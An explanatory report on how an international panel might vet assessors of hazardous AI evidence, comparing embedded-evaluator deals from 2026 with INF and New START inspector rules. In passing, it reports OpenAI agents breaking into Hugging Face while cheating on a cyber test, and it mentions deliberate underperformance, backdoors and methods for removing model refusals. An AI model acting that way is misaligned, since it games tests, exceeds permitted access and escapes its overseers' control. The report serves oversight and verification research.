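# Security vetting of international staff who assess hazardous AI evidence

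## Why security clearances stop at national borders

Security vetting is the investigation of a person's history, ties and conduct before, and often during, access to secrets. Governments vet their own officials, soldiers and contractors. International bodies that handle sensitive material, such as those that inspect nuclear and chemical plants, have had to find their own ways of deciding whom to trust. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could create the same need. It might require states to halt or restrict training once a model reaches an agreed level of dangerous capability, called a training trigger. An assessor would then have to read the evidence that a model had reached that level and judge whether it is sound, and some of that evidence may itself be dangerous or secret.

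No agreement of this kind is in force. If one were, and the US government told China that a model had crossed the trigger and both countries must stop training, Chinese officials would ask who had seen the proof and why they should believe those people. Naming cleared American experts would do little to reassure them, because those experts work under American law and owe their access to one party in the dispute. Giving Beijing the whole file might settle the doubt, but it would also give a rival the dangerous material and perhaps reveal how American intelligence obtained it. A panel of experts from several countries would need someone to vet its members, but security clearances come from states, and rival states do not accept each other's. The same problem would arise if China made the claim and the United States doubted it.

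### Evidence that can do harm

Hazardous AI evidence is material that shows what an AI model can do and that could cause harm if disclosed. Most evidence about AI models, such as a score on a mathematics test, is safe to publish. Evidence of a harmful capability can be dangerous to disclose because the most convincing proof is usually a record of the model using that capability.

For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of its model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The specialists judged how much closer the model could bring a motivated novice to competent execution, and noted where it gave real step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. The resulting scores are harmless, but the transcripts behind a high score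 would amount to instructions corrected by an expert. An assessor who saw only the scores would have to trust the panel's judgement.

In cyber security, evidence of what a model can do can also be a weapon. To show that a model can break into well-defended software, a tester produces a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain control of a system. Anyone with a copy can use it until the software's maker repairs the flaw. The danger fades as users install the repair, whereas a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous.

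Intelligence reports carry a different risk because they can expose their sources. Suppose an informant inside a foreign laboratory tells a government that a model has passed the trigger. Even without technical detail, the government's report could identify the informant if it describes a meeting that only a few people attended. The government will therefore want to choose everyone who reads it.

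Commercial secrecy complicates the problem. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Assessors need some of both kinds. A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and outside testers told Reuters that information the companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). A foreign government that receives a redacted document cannot tell whether the redactions protect the public or a company's competitive advantage.

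### What a clearance is, and why it is national

A security clearance is a government's formal decision, based on vetting, that a person may see information up to a stated level of secrecy. A clearance alone gives access to very little, because two other rules apply. The need-to-know rule limits a cleared person to what their current task requires. Originator control lets whoever supplied secret information decide who else may see it. If a British agency gives an American office a report on a foreign model, the Americans cannot pass it to a third country without British consent, whatever clearances the people there hold. An international panel working from a file with four suppliers would need permission from all four for each reader.

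Each country makes its own clearance decisions partly because of where the records are. An investigator works from police files, tax and employment histories, interviews with people who know the applicant, and whatever the country's intelligence services hold. A British investigator can obtain most of this for someone who grew up in Leeds, but for someone who grew up in Chengdu would need help from Chinese authorities and could not know what they had left out.

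Punishment for leaks is national too. A cleared American who leaks American secrets faces prosecution in an American court, and that threat helps deter leaks. A foreign assessor who leaks the same document and returns home may face no charge there, and may even benefit if the leak served the home government.

Vetting also tests loyalty to a particular state. In the United States, Executive Order 12968 (1995) restricts eligibility for access to classified information, with narrow exceptions, to citizens whose history indicates loyalty to the country. This test is sensible for a state guarding its own secrets, but it cannot serve as an international standard. A Chinese official whose record showed loyalty to the United States would be unfit for secret work in Beijing for that reason. Allies can reduce the problem by agreeing to rely on each other's checks, as NATO members do, but rivals lack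 the trust such agreements require.

Events in June 2026 showed that nationality can quickly become the test for access to AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying. An executive order issued earlier that month had set up a voluntary government preview of certain models before release, with a classified threshold for deciding which models count. Foreign governments therefore cannot read the threshold, let alone the evidence that a model meets it. Both measures govern access to models rather than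 security clearances, but either could hinder an international panel that wanted to test an American model itself.

### Who reads the evidence in 2026

Developers' own staff see the most evidence. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta all run internal safety and security teams. They add that developers also rely increasingly on outsiders, because commercial pressure can leave insiders with blind spots.

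Two government offices stand out among those outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models. Hurel and colleagues note that the US government shifted CAISI's mandate towards national security in 2025, and its work now includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Government offices are suited to hazardous evidence because they can employ people with national clearances and handle classified material. But a rival state will treat a finding from either office as a claim by the British or American government.

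Private evaluators make up the rest. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures how far AI models can carry out long tasks; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly pursue their own goals; and Irregular, which specialises in cyber security. They have usually gained access through contracts. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements, which treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, but a transcript that could help someone make a pathogen would still be just as dangerous after that. The excerpts also do not provide for background checks on individuals.

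A rival government that asks for the names of the people who have read all the evidence may learn that nobody has. That might have been the answer in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with some independence) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber security test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and faced so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

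### The embedded evaluators and how companies choose them

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working on its premises. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full passage from Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

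Politicians soon took up part of the idea. At the end of September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to using independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

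Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest of three access tiers, and it needs approval to publish.

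Some of these terms are private versions of state secrecy rules. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that binding agreements cover the METR team and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, which is in effect a need-to-know rule. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

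OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the clearest statement on vetting from any of these arrangements. OpenAI must review and approve each embedded staff member before the six-week pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce gives no criteria for the screening. Its staff can take disputes over the terms to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

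This is a kind of vetting, carried out by the party being examined. That makes some sense between a company and a contractor, because the secrets at risk are the company's. Between rival states, it would let the inspected country decide who inspects it without having to explain its reasons. The screening also addresses a narrower concern than espionage. The Indian Express reported that the worry behind the autumn's negotiations was that evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. The remedies discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Neither Transluce's account of its terms nor the reported terms of METR's work at Anthropic mentions a government clearance.

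Critics have concentrated on access and independence. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and it must bring OpenAI in before holding substantive conversations with employees who approach its team and are not on an approved list. Gyges doubts METR's independence from Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September,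 asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator.

For an international trigger, the restrictions on publication may matter more than any of this. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those are the models most likely to reach a new threshold first. Its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the fullest account outside Transluce stays within OpenAI's own structure. A foreign government would have to trust the company, the evaluator and the committee without seeing what they had read. Diplomats also have no settled model to borrow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no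 standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI told public radio much the same in November.

### Between governments

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Either government could use the channel to warn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but the other would still need people it trusts to assess the evidence before it had reason to believe the warning.

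As of late November 2026, no international body appears to have its own cleared AI assessors. The network of AI safety and security institutes that governments have built since 2023 links national offices, each with its own staff. The European Union's AI Office comes closer. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. These powers have a published legal basis, which RUSI contrasts with the classified American threshold. But the AI Office regulates only one bloc, and developers have been reluctant to open their models to it for that reason.

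## Deciding what assessors must see and what could go wrong

An international panel has to settle what its members will read before anyone can decide how strictly to vet them. Someone must list the evidence and then grant the least access that still allows a sound judgement. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on how AI developers use outside reviewers, also recommends giving reviewers only the minimum information necessary. Developers have a commercial reason to favour this rule, while an international panel would need it for safety.

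### Twelve assessors and 21 days

In an invented case, State A reports that one of its companies has trained a model that crosses the trigger for biological capability, meaning that it can give a novice enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. If the report is right, A and its rival, State B, must both stop training. A panel of twelve assessors has 21 days to judge the report. Three are from A, three from B and six from third states. B's government suspects that A is exaggerating the danger to stall B's laboratories. A's company wants to sell the model, so it may privately hope that the panel rejects the report.

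Twenty-one days contain only 15 working days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. The panel will therefore spend most of its time checking evidence that other people produced.

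In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set three conditions for an evaluation that one state could accept from another. The tests must run on the right model, they must measure the property in dispute, and both sides must be able to protect their secrets during testing. The first two are reasons to show assessors more, and the third is a reason to show them less.

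### Six kinds of evidence

A summary score shows the panel what the developer claims. Scher and Thiergart think self-reported results provide very little confidence on their own. Even an honest summary can mislead. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A reader with only the headline result could not have spotted those faults, and the same would be true of a biology score. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to create a weapon, and a biologist would have to read the questions to tell which. A disloyal reader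 would learn little from the score beyond roughly how far A's company has got.

Test transcripts are much stronger evidence. One complete and correct answer is enough to show that a model can do something, provided that the transcript is genuine. Failures prove less, because even many of them may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts help reviewers verify results and find mistakes in method, but may also reveal details about specific pathogens. They suggest that companies redact sensitive material that is not core to the result. In biological cases, the sensitive material is often core to the result, because the assessor has to decide whether each step would work in a laboratory. A disloyal biologist could also leak this material without taking a copy, since remembering one corrected step might be enough.

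The panel also needs to know how the testers drew the capability out of the model, a process researchers call elicitation. They may use special prompts, extra training on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. Scaffolding can change a model's performance considerably without changing the model. If A's model helps a novice only after specialists have spent weeks tuning it, the panel may have to decide whether the trigger covers that. Elicitation methods may also be the most useful thing in the file to a spy. A way of removing a model's refusals might work on other models, including those that anyone can download, whereas a transcript helps with one pathogen.

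Live queries let assessors put new questions to the model, so they don't have to rely on transcripts that A could have invented or selected. They still need to know which model is answering. Scher and Thiergart describe a check that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code. The check produces a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code, which an inspector compares with the fingerprint from training or deployment. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state. As a fallback, they suggested that inspectors watch the developer's researchers run the tests.

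An assessor who can query a model directly can also misuse it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to prepare a cyberattack. Secrets can also leak from the assessor to the company. If an expert from B asks questions based on B's classified biodefence research, A's company could learn about that research from its logs.

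Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Studying them directly can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, or show that a model is deliberately underperforming. That would matter a great deal if A denied that its model was dangerous, but in the example A asserts it, so the panel can test the claim from the model's answers. Handing over weights is also risky because a leak is hard to reverse. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. They class this as accidental exposure, although someone must have chosen to upload the files.

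Intelligence reports can address whether a more capable model exists elsewhere, which no developer's file can settle. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments look for undeclared models through spies, whistleblowers and signs of unusual automation in the economy. But a panel can hardly judge such a report without knowing where it came from, the detail most likely to expose an informant. The twelve assessors do not need intelligence because A has declared the model. If B instead accused A of hiding one, intelligence might be the panel's only evidence at the start.

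A reasonable minimum for the panel would be the scores, the test questions and grading rules, the elicitation methods, transcripts that the panel itself selects, and some supervised live queries. The weights would stay with the company. Not all twelve people need to read everything.

The embedded assessors at OpenAI may see more than the trigger panel in some respects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models from different points in training, and discussions with staff. Each assessor gets some of these, depending on what its evaluation needs. The assessors' task is also broader than the panel's, which is to judge one capability. Apollo Research, for instance, is looking for covert misbehaviour, which requires evidence about how the company trained and monitored its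 models.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

The most detailed public attempt to match types of access with security risks is the Access–Risk Matrix that Hurel and colleagues published through RUSI in May 2026. They developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including evaluators, cyber security specialists and staff of AI companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

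The matrix has eight rows, one for each type of access: queries, reading a model's internals, changing those internals, configuration, training data, evaluation data and results, connected tools, and computing infrastructure. (The paper's text gives the number of types as six in one place and seven in another.) The columns cover seven security risks and one outcome, weaponisation. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited.

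The ratings for three of the rows bear most directly on the panel's choices:

| Risk | Evaluation data and results | Queries | Reading model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Low | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Medium | High | Medium |
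| Weaponisation (using the model's capabilities to do harm) | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | Low | High |
| Credential compromise (stolen logins or keys) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts its permission) | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |

The high rating for accidental exposure fits the panel's problem well. People copy, store and discuss the findings and methods in evaluation files, so an honest assessor can expose them by mistake. The matrix also supports keeping the weights out of the file, and Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access.

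A panel that relied on the low rating for weaponisation would give its most dangerous documents too little protection. The rating refers to how much the evidence contributes to an attack, not how many people the attack could kill. The matrix also puts scores and transcripts in the same row. The reason it gives for the low rating is that a developer's threat models could help attackers choose targets, which is a minor concern compared with a transcript containing workable instructions for a pathogen.

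Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They based the ratings on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents, since developers disclose few incidents and nobody has measured how often evaluators leak. Google, which develops frontier models and so has a stake in how much outsiders see, supported the project. The paper covers only closed models and access by private evaluators or independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators and law enforcement, so it offers no direct guidance on an assessor whose own government might be the adversary. It is still a useful checklist, and a panel could keep the rows and columns, add a separate row for transcripts and rate the risks again.

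### Three levels of access

Hurel and colleagues borrowed their scale of access from Charnock and colleagues, who define three access levels by combining three things a developer can grant: contact with the model, information about it, and time.

At Access Level 1, evaluators have "black-box" access. They can question the model and see its answers, including its written reasoning, but cannot look inside it. They receive basic information about the model's training and the developer's statements about its own test results. This level gives basic assurance, and Charnock and colleagues think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

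Access Level 2 adds "grey-box" tools. Evaluators can fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words, which gives a more precise estimate of its abilities than sampling its answers. They also get a detailed description of how the developer tested the model. This level might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.

Access Level 3 is "white-box" access, which lets evaluators study and alter the model's internal workings. Evaluators also get full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 working days to use them. Charnock and colleagues propose it for cases such as a step change in capability, where a decision to release the model depends on the results. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That may be changing. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*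 that the research company Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models under one of the November agreements.

None of the levels fits the twelve assessors exactly. A training trigger is a serious decision, which suggests Level 3, but the panel has no time for white-box work and little need for it. It needs the full transcripts, however, which the scheme reserves for Level 3. Charnock and colleagues say that developers need not offer the same level in every respect, so the panel could combine Level 1 access to the model with Level 3 information about the tests. If the panel doubted A's account of the elicitation, A's company could repeat the fine-tuning while assessors watched.

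The levels also do not rank danger to the public. Level 1 includes a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to switch off its safety filters. This is the least sensitive arrangement for a developer worried about losing its designs, but for a government worried about biological weapons, an unsupervised hour with that version could be worse than a look at the model's internal probabilities. The panel should therefore base its vetting on what a reader could learn in each session, whatever level the developer assigns it.

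### Four harms and their safeguards

Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse of access from unintentional compromise. An international panel faces two further problems, because an assessor can do serious damage without revealing anything.

**Spying for a state.** An assessor from B might describe A's elicitation methods to B's own laboratories. Even if B did not want a weapon, it could use those methods to get more from its own models. Assessors from third states might also spy, for money or because someone has threatened their families. The natural safeguards are to investigate candidates' ties and finances before appointment and to limit what each person reads afterwards, since each additional reader of a transcript makes a leak more likely.

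**Unauthorised disclosure.** Some people leak because they believe the public ought to know. They may have spotless records and no foreign ties, so an investigation that looks for spies could easily pass them. People may also disagree about whether a disclosure was wrong. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An assessor who thinks the panel is concealing a danger needs an authorised person to tell, because otherwise they can only stay silent or leak.

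Training and equipment that make mistakes difficult protect against carelessness better than more thorough vetting does. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Those figures do not show that anyone sought help with a weapon, but investigating the contractors more thoroughly would not have prevented the lapse.

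**A distorted verdict.** B's assessors might deny that the model crossed the trigger so that B can keep training. An assessor from A might do the same to protect A's company, or support a weak claim because A's government wants B to stop. None of them would have to disclose a secret, so a clean security record is weak evidence that an assessor will judge honestly. The panel needs declarations of interest, written reasons, and a voting rule that prevents one state's assessors from deciding the outcome. Written reasons also help catch honest errors. The Frontier Model Forum lists several that reviewers find in safety arguments, such as treating an absence of evidence as proof of safety.

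This safeguard conflicts with the one against spying. If only one biologist reads the decisive transcript, the other eleven assessors must take her word for what it shows. At least one other qualified person should read it, preferably someone whose government would gain from the opposite verdict, though that may be the person A least wants to admit.

**Obstruction.** An assessor who asks for another test every few days can use up the 21 days without casting a dishonest vote. The inspected side can also use up the time by withholding material. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets the company withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's four assessors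 can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Obstruction is hard to prove because each of these limits could have an honest reason.

A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the missing passages matter. Anthropic gave METR both drafts of a 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Apollo's terms include a weaker remedy for what it learns from conversations with employees. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

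A treaty could add deadlines for delivering evidence and a rule for what happens when a state misses them. The rule would have to count against whichever state withheld the material. Presuming that the trigger had been met would let A report the crossing, withhold the transcripts and halt B's training without proof. Presuming that the trigger had not been met would reward B for refusing to let assessors question one of its own suspect models.

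## Choosing between a state's own inspectors and international staff

How strictly the trigger panel must vet its members depends largely on who employs them. Arms control offers two models. When rivals inspect each other, each sends its own officials, and a sensible host assumes that the visitors report to an intelligence service. The host relies on name lists, escorts and limits on what they see, rather than trying to establish their loyalty. When an international body inspects, governments that distrust each other all have to trust the same staff.

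The three assessors from State B in the invented case could be B's own officials or staff of an international agency. If they are B's officials, State A gains little from investigating their loyalties, because it already knows they serve B. If they work for the agency, A may let them read much more, but it then needs good reason to believe they will not pass on what they read.

### American and Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty

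The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987). Each country sent its own inspectors to check the other's declared stocks, watch the destruction and make short-notice visits to missile sites.

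Each country picked inspectors from among its own citizens, vetted them however it liked and sent the other side their names, so neither had to recognise the other's security clearances. The host had 20 days to respond to a list, and in that time it could check the names against its own intelligence files. This check is much narrower than vetting but needs no help from the other government.

The host had more power to refuse resident inspectors than inspectors on short visits. It could reject a proposed resident inspector without giving a reason. For short visits, the treaty provided only that the host would tell the other side it agreed to each name. The host could have any inspector removed from the list for breaking the inspection rules, or for a past crime or expulsion. The host itself decided whether one of these grounds applied, and the other side then had to withdraw the person immediately.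 The stricter rule for residents makes sense, because someone who lives beside a missile factory has months to learn its routines and get to know its workers.

During a visit, the host's escorts decided where the inspectors could travel. They examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure it had no use beyond the inspection. On most short visits, the inspectors could carry a camera but not use it. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, which produced two prints, one for each government. Inspectors could measure a banned missile from the outside but had no right to open it.

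The treaty also bound inspectors to secrecy, even after they left the job. An exception relevant to AI let them disclose what they had learned if their own government gave permission. A Soviet inspector could therefore tell Moscow everything he had seen in the United States. The rule might keep information from the press or third countries, but only the escorts and the limits on access kept it from the rival government.

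### The residents of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes the Americans who lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missile. The Americans needed a permanent post because the treaty still allowed the Soviet Union to make a missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one.

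Inspectors at the gate mostly took measurements. The factory had to declare any outgoing shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles, and image a sealed canister to see the outline of its contents. Eight times a year they could look inside a canister, with an escort present and the missile still in place. They could patrol the perimeter but had no right to enter the workshops. Under the treaty, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site with permission, and only for leisure.

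The two governments signed their agreed statement on procedures for Votkinsk in December 1988, six months after the treaty took effect. An AI panel with 21 days would have to settle such details before anyone reported a crossing.

The inspections did not require trust at the start, because the Americans at the gate wanted to know the length and diameter of a missile stage, which the Soviet Union could reveal without serious harm. Trust may have grown later. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the American inspection work, told The Moscow Times (2012) that growing trust had helped the two countries keep securing and dismantling weapons as their relations changed. The agency was describing its own programme, so its account may be too favourable.

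### New START's narrower right to refuse

New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept the same model but had no resident inspectors. It also specified the grounds on which a state could refuse a proposed inspector.

| Term | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of inspectors | Citizens of the inspecting country | Citizens of the inspecting country |
| Size of inspector lists | Up to 200 names for short visits and 200 for resident posts | Up to 300 names |
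| First exchange of lists | Within 1 day of the treaty taking effect | Within 25 days |
| Refusing a proposed inspector | Resident posts: any reason. Short visits: no stated right to refuse someone as unacceptable | Criminal indictment or conviction, expulsion, or earlier removal for breaking inspection rules |

The narrow grounds for refusal protect the inspecting country, because the host cannot reject every missile expert on the list. But the host must also admit an inspector it strongly suspects of spying if it has never prosecuted or expelled that person. The host can refuse a member of the aircrew simply as unacceptable. Aircrew are easier to replace, and refusing one does not weaken the inspection.

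New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets similar grounds for removing inspectors whom the host has already accepted. If the host notifies the other side that an inspector has a conviction or has broken the rules, the other side must promptly recall that person. For smaller problems, an escort complains to the team leader, who must keep the problem from happening again. If they cannot agree, the escort can record the complaint in the inspection report and the leader can add a reply.

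Neither treaty requires the host to decide whether an inspector is honest. An assessor of AI evidence could meet all of New START's conditions and still be a serving intelligence officer.

### Who inspected under past agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In April 2026, about 60 professionals and students spent two days using it to look for lessons for AI. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 verification mechanisms by who carries them out. A mechanism here is a procedure in an agreement for checking that the parties comply, and one agreement may contain several.

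Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two parties, 58 use the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral agreements, the parties' own inspectors carry out 53 percent of the 38 mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carries out 26 percent, and an existing outside body carries out 21 percent.

The results for challenge verification, in which one state suspects another of a breach and asks for an inspection, are more relevant to a disputed AI claim. Institutional bodies handle 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21 percent of all mechanisms in the database. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial cases. That is plausible, since an accused state can easily dismiss its accuser's inspectors as biased. But 13 is a small number, and it counts procedures in agreements, not how often anyone used them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write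 that states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron, and in a dispute between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power.

Chennery and colleagues find the 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues find them in 33. Neither explains the difference, which hardly affects the percentages. A larger problem is that the mechanisms are not independent. The agreements average about three mechanisms each, and a few long US–Soviet ones could account for much of the bilateral total.

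The pattern also cannot show which model works better. The superpowers already had large intelligence services and many officials with clearances, so sending their own people was the obvious choice. A treaty with more than a hundred members could hardly arrange for each to inspect all the others. The database records what negotiators chose under those conditions. Comparing the models would also require data on how much cheating each one caught and how many secrets each one lost.

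The two teams draw different lessons from the same data. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for the long term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral arrangements will not be enough and that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has about 100 international civil servants who verify the chemical weapons ban, and its rules forbid them to take instructions from any government.

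### Evidence that a reader can remember

An escort can stop a visitor from entering a room, taking a photograph or leaving with a document, but not from remembering useful information they have read. At Votkinsk this was manageable because the inspectors needed only a few dimensions and the host could keep missile designs out of sight. The panel in the invented case has to read the actual transcripts and elicitation methods, so the host cannot keep the sensitive material out of sight.

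Some of INF's methods would still help. A's staff could run the tests while B's officials watched, much as Soviet escorts took photographs for American inspectors. A could also ban note-taking and show each transcript only once, which would make it harder to retain long exploits or lists of laboratory conditions. A biologist could still remember a single corrected step, however. Denying assessors time to study the transcript would reduce this risk but make it harder for them to judge the evidence.

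Reciprocity may also be weaker for AI than it was for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew how to build the missiles, and each had inspectors at the other's factory, so neither expected to learn much more than it gave away. If state A's laboratories are a year ahead of state B's, B gains more from an exchange of visits. A would have good reason to refuse equal access, and B would then suspect that A had something to hide.

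The harm from a remembered transcript depends partly on who read it. A large state with its own biodefence laboratories might learn little from a model's advice to a novice, and would have strong reasons to keep that advice from terrorists. It could gain much more from A's elicitation methods. Escorts may therefore be enough for some evidence that would be very dangerous if made public, but inadequate for evidence that looks much less alarming.

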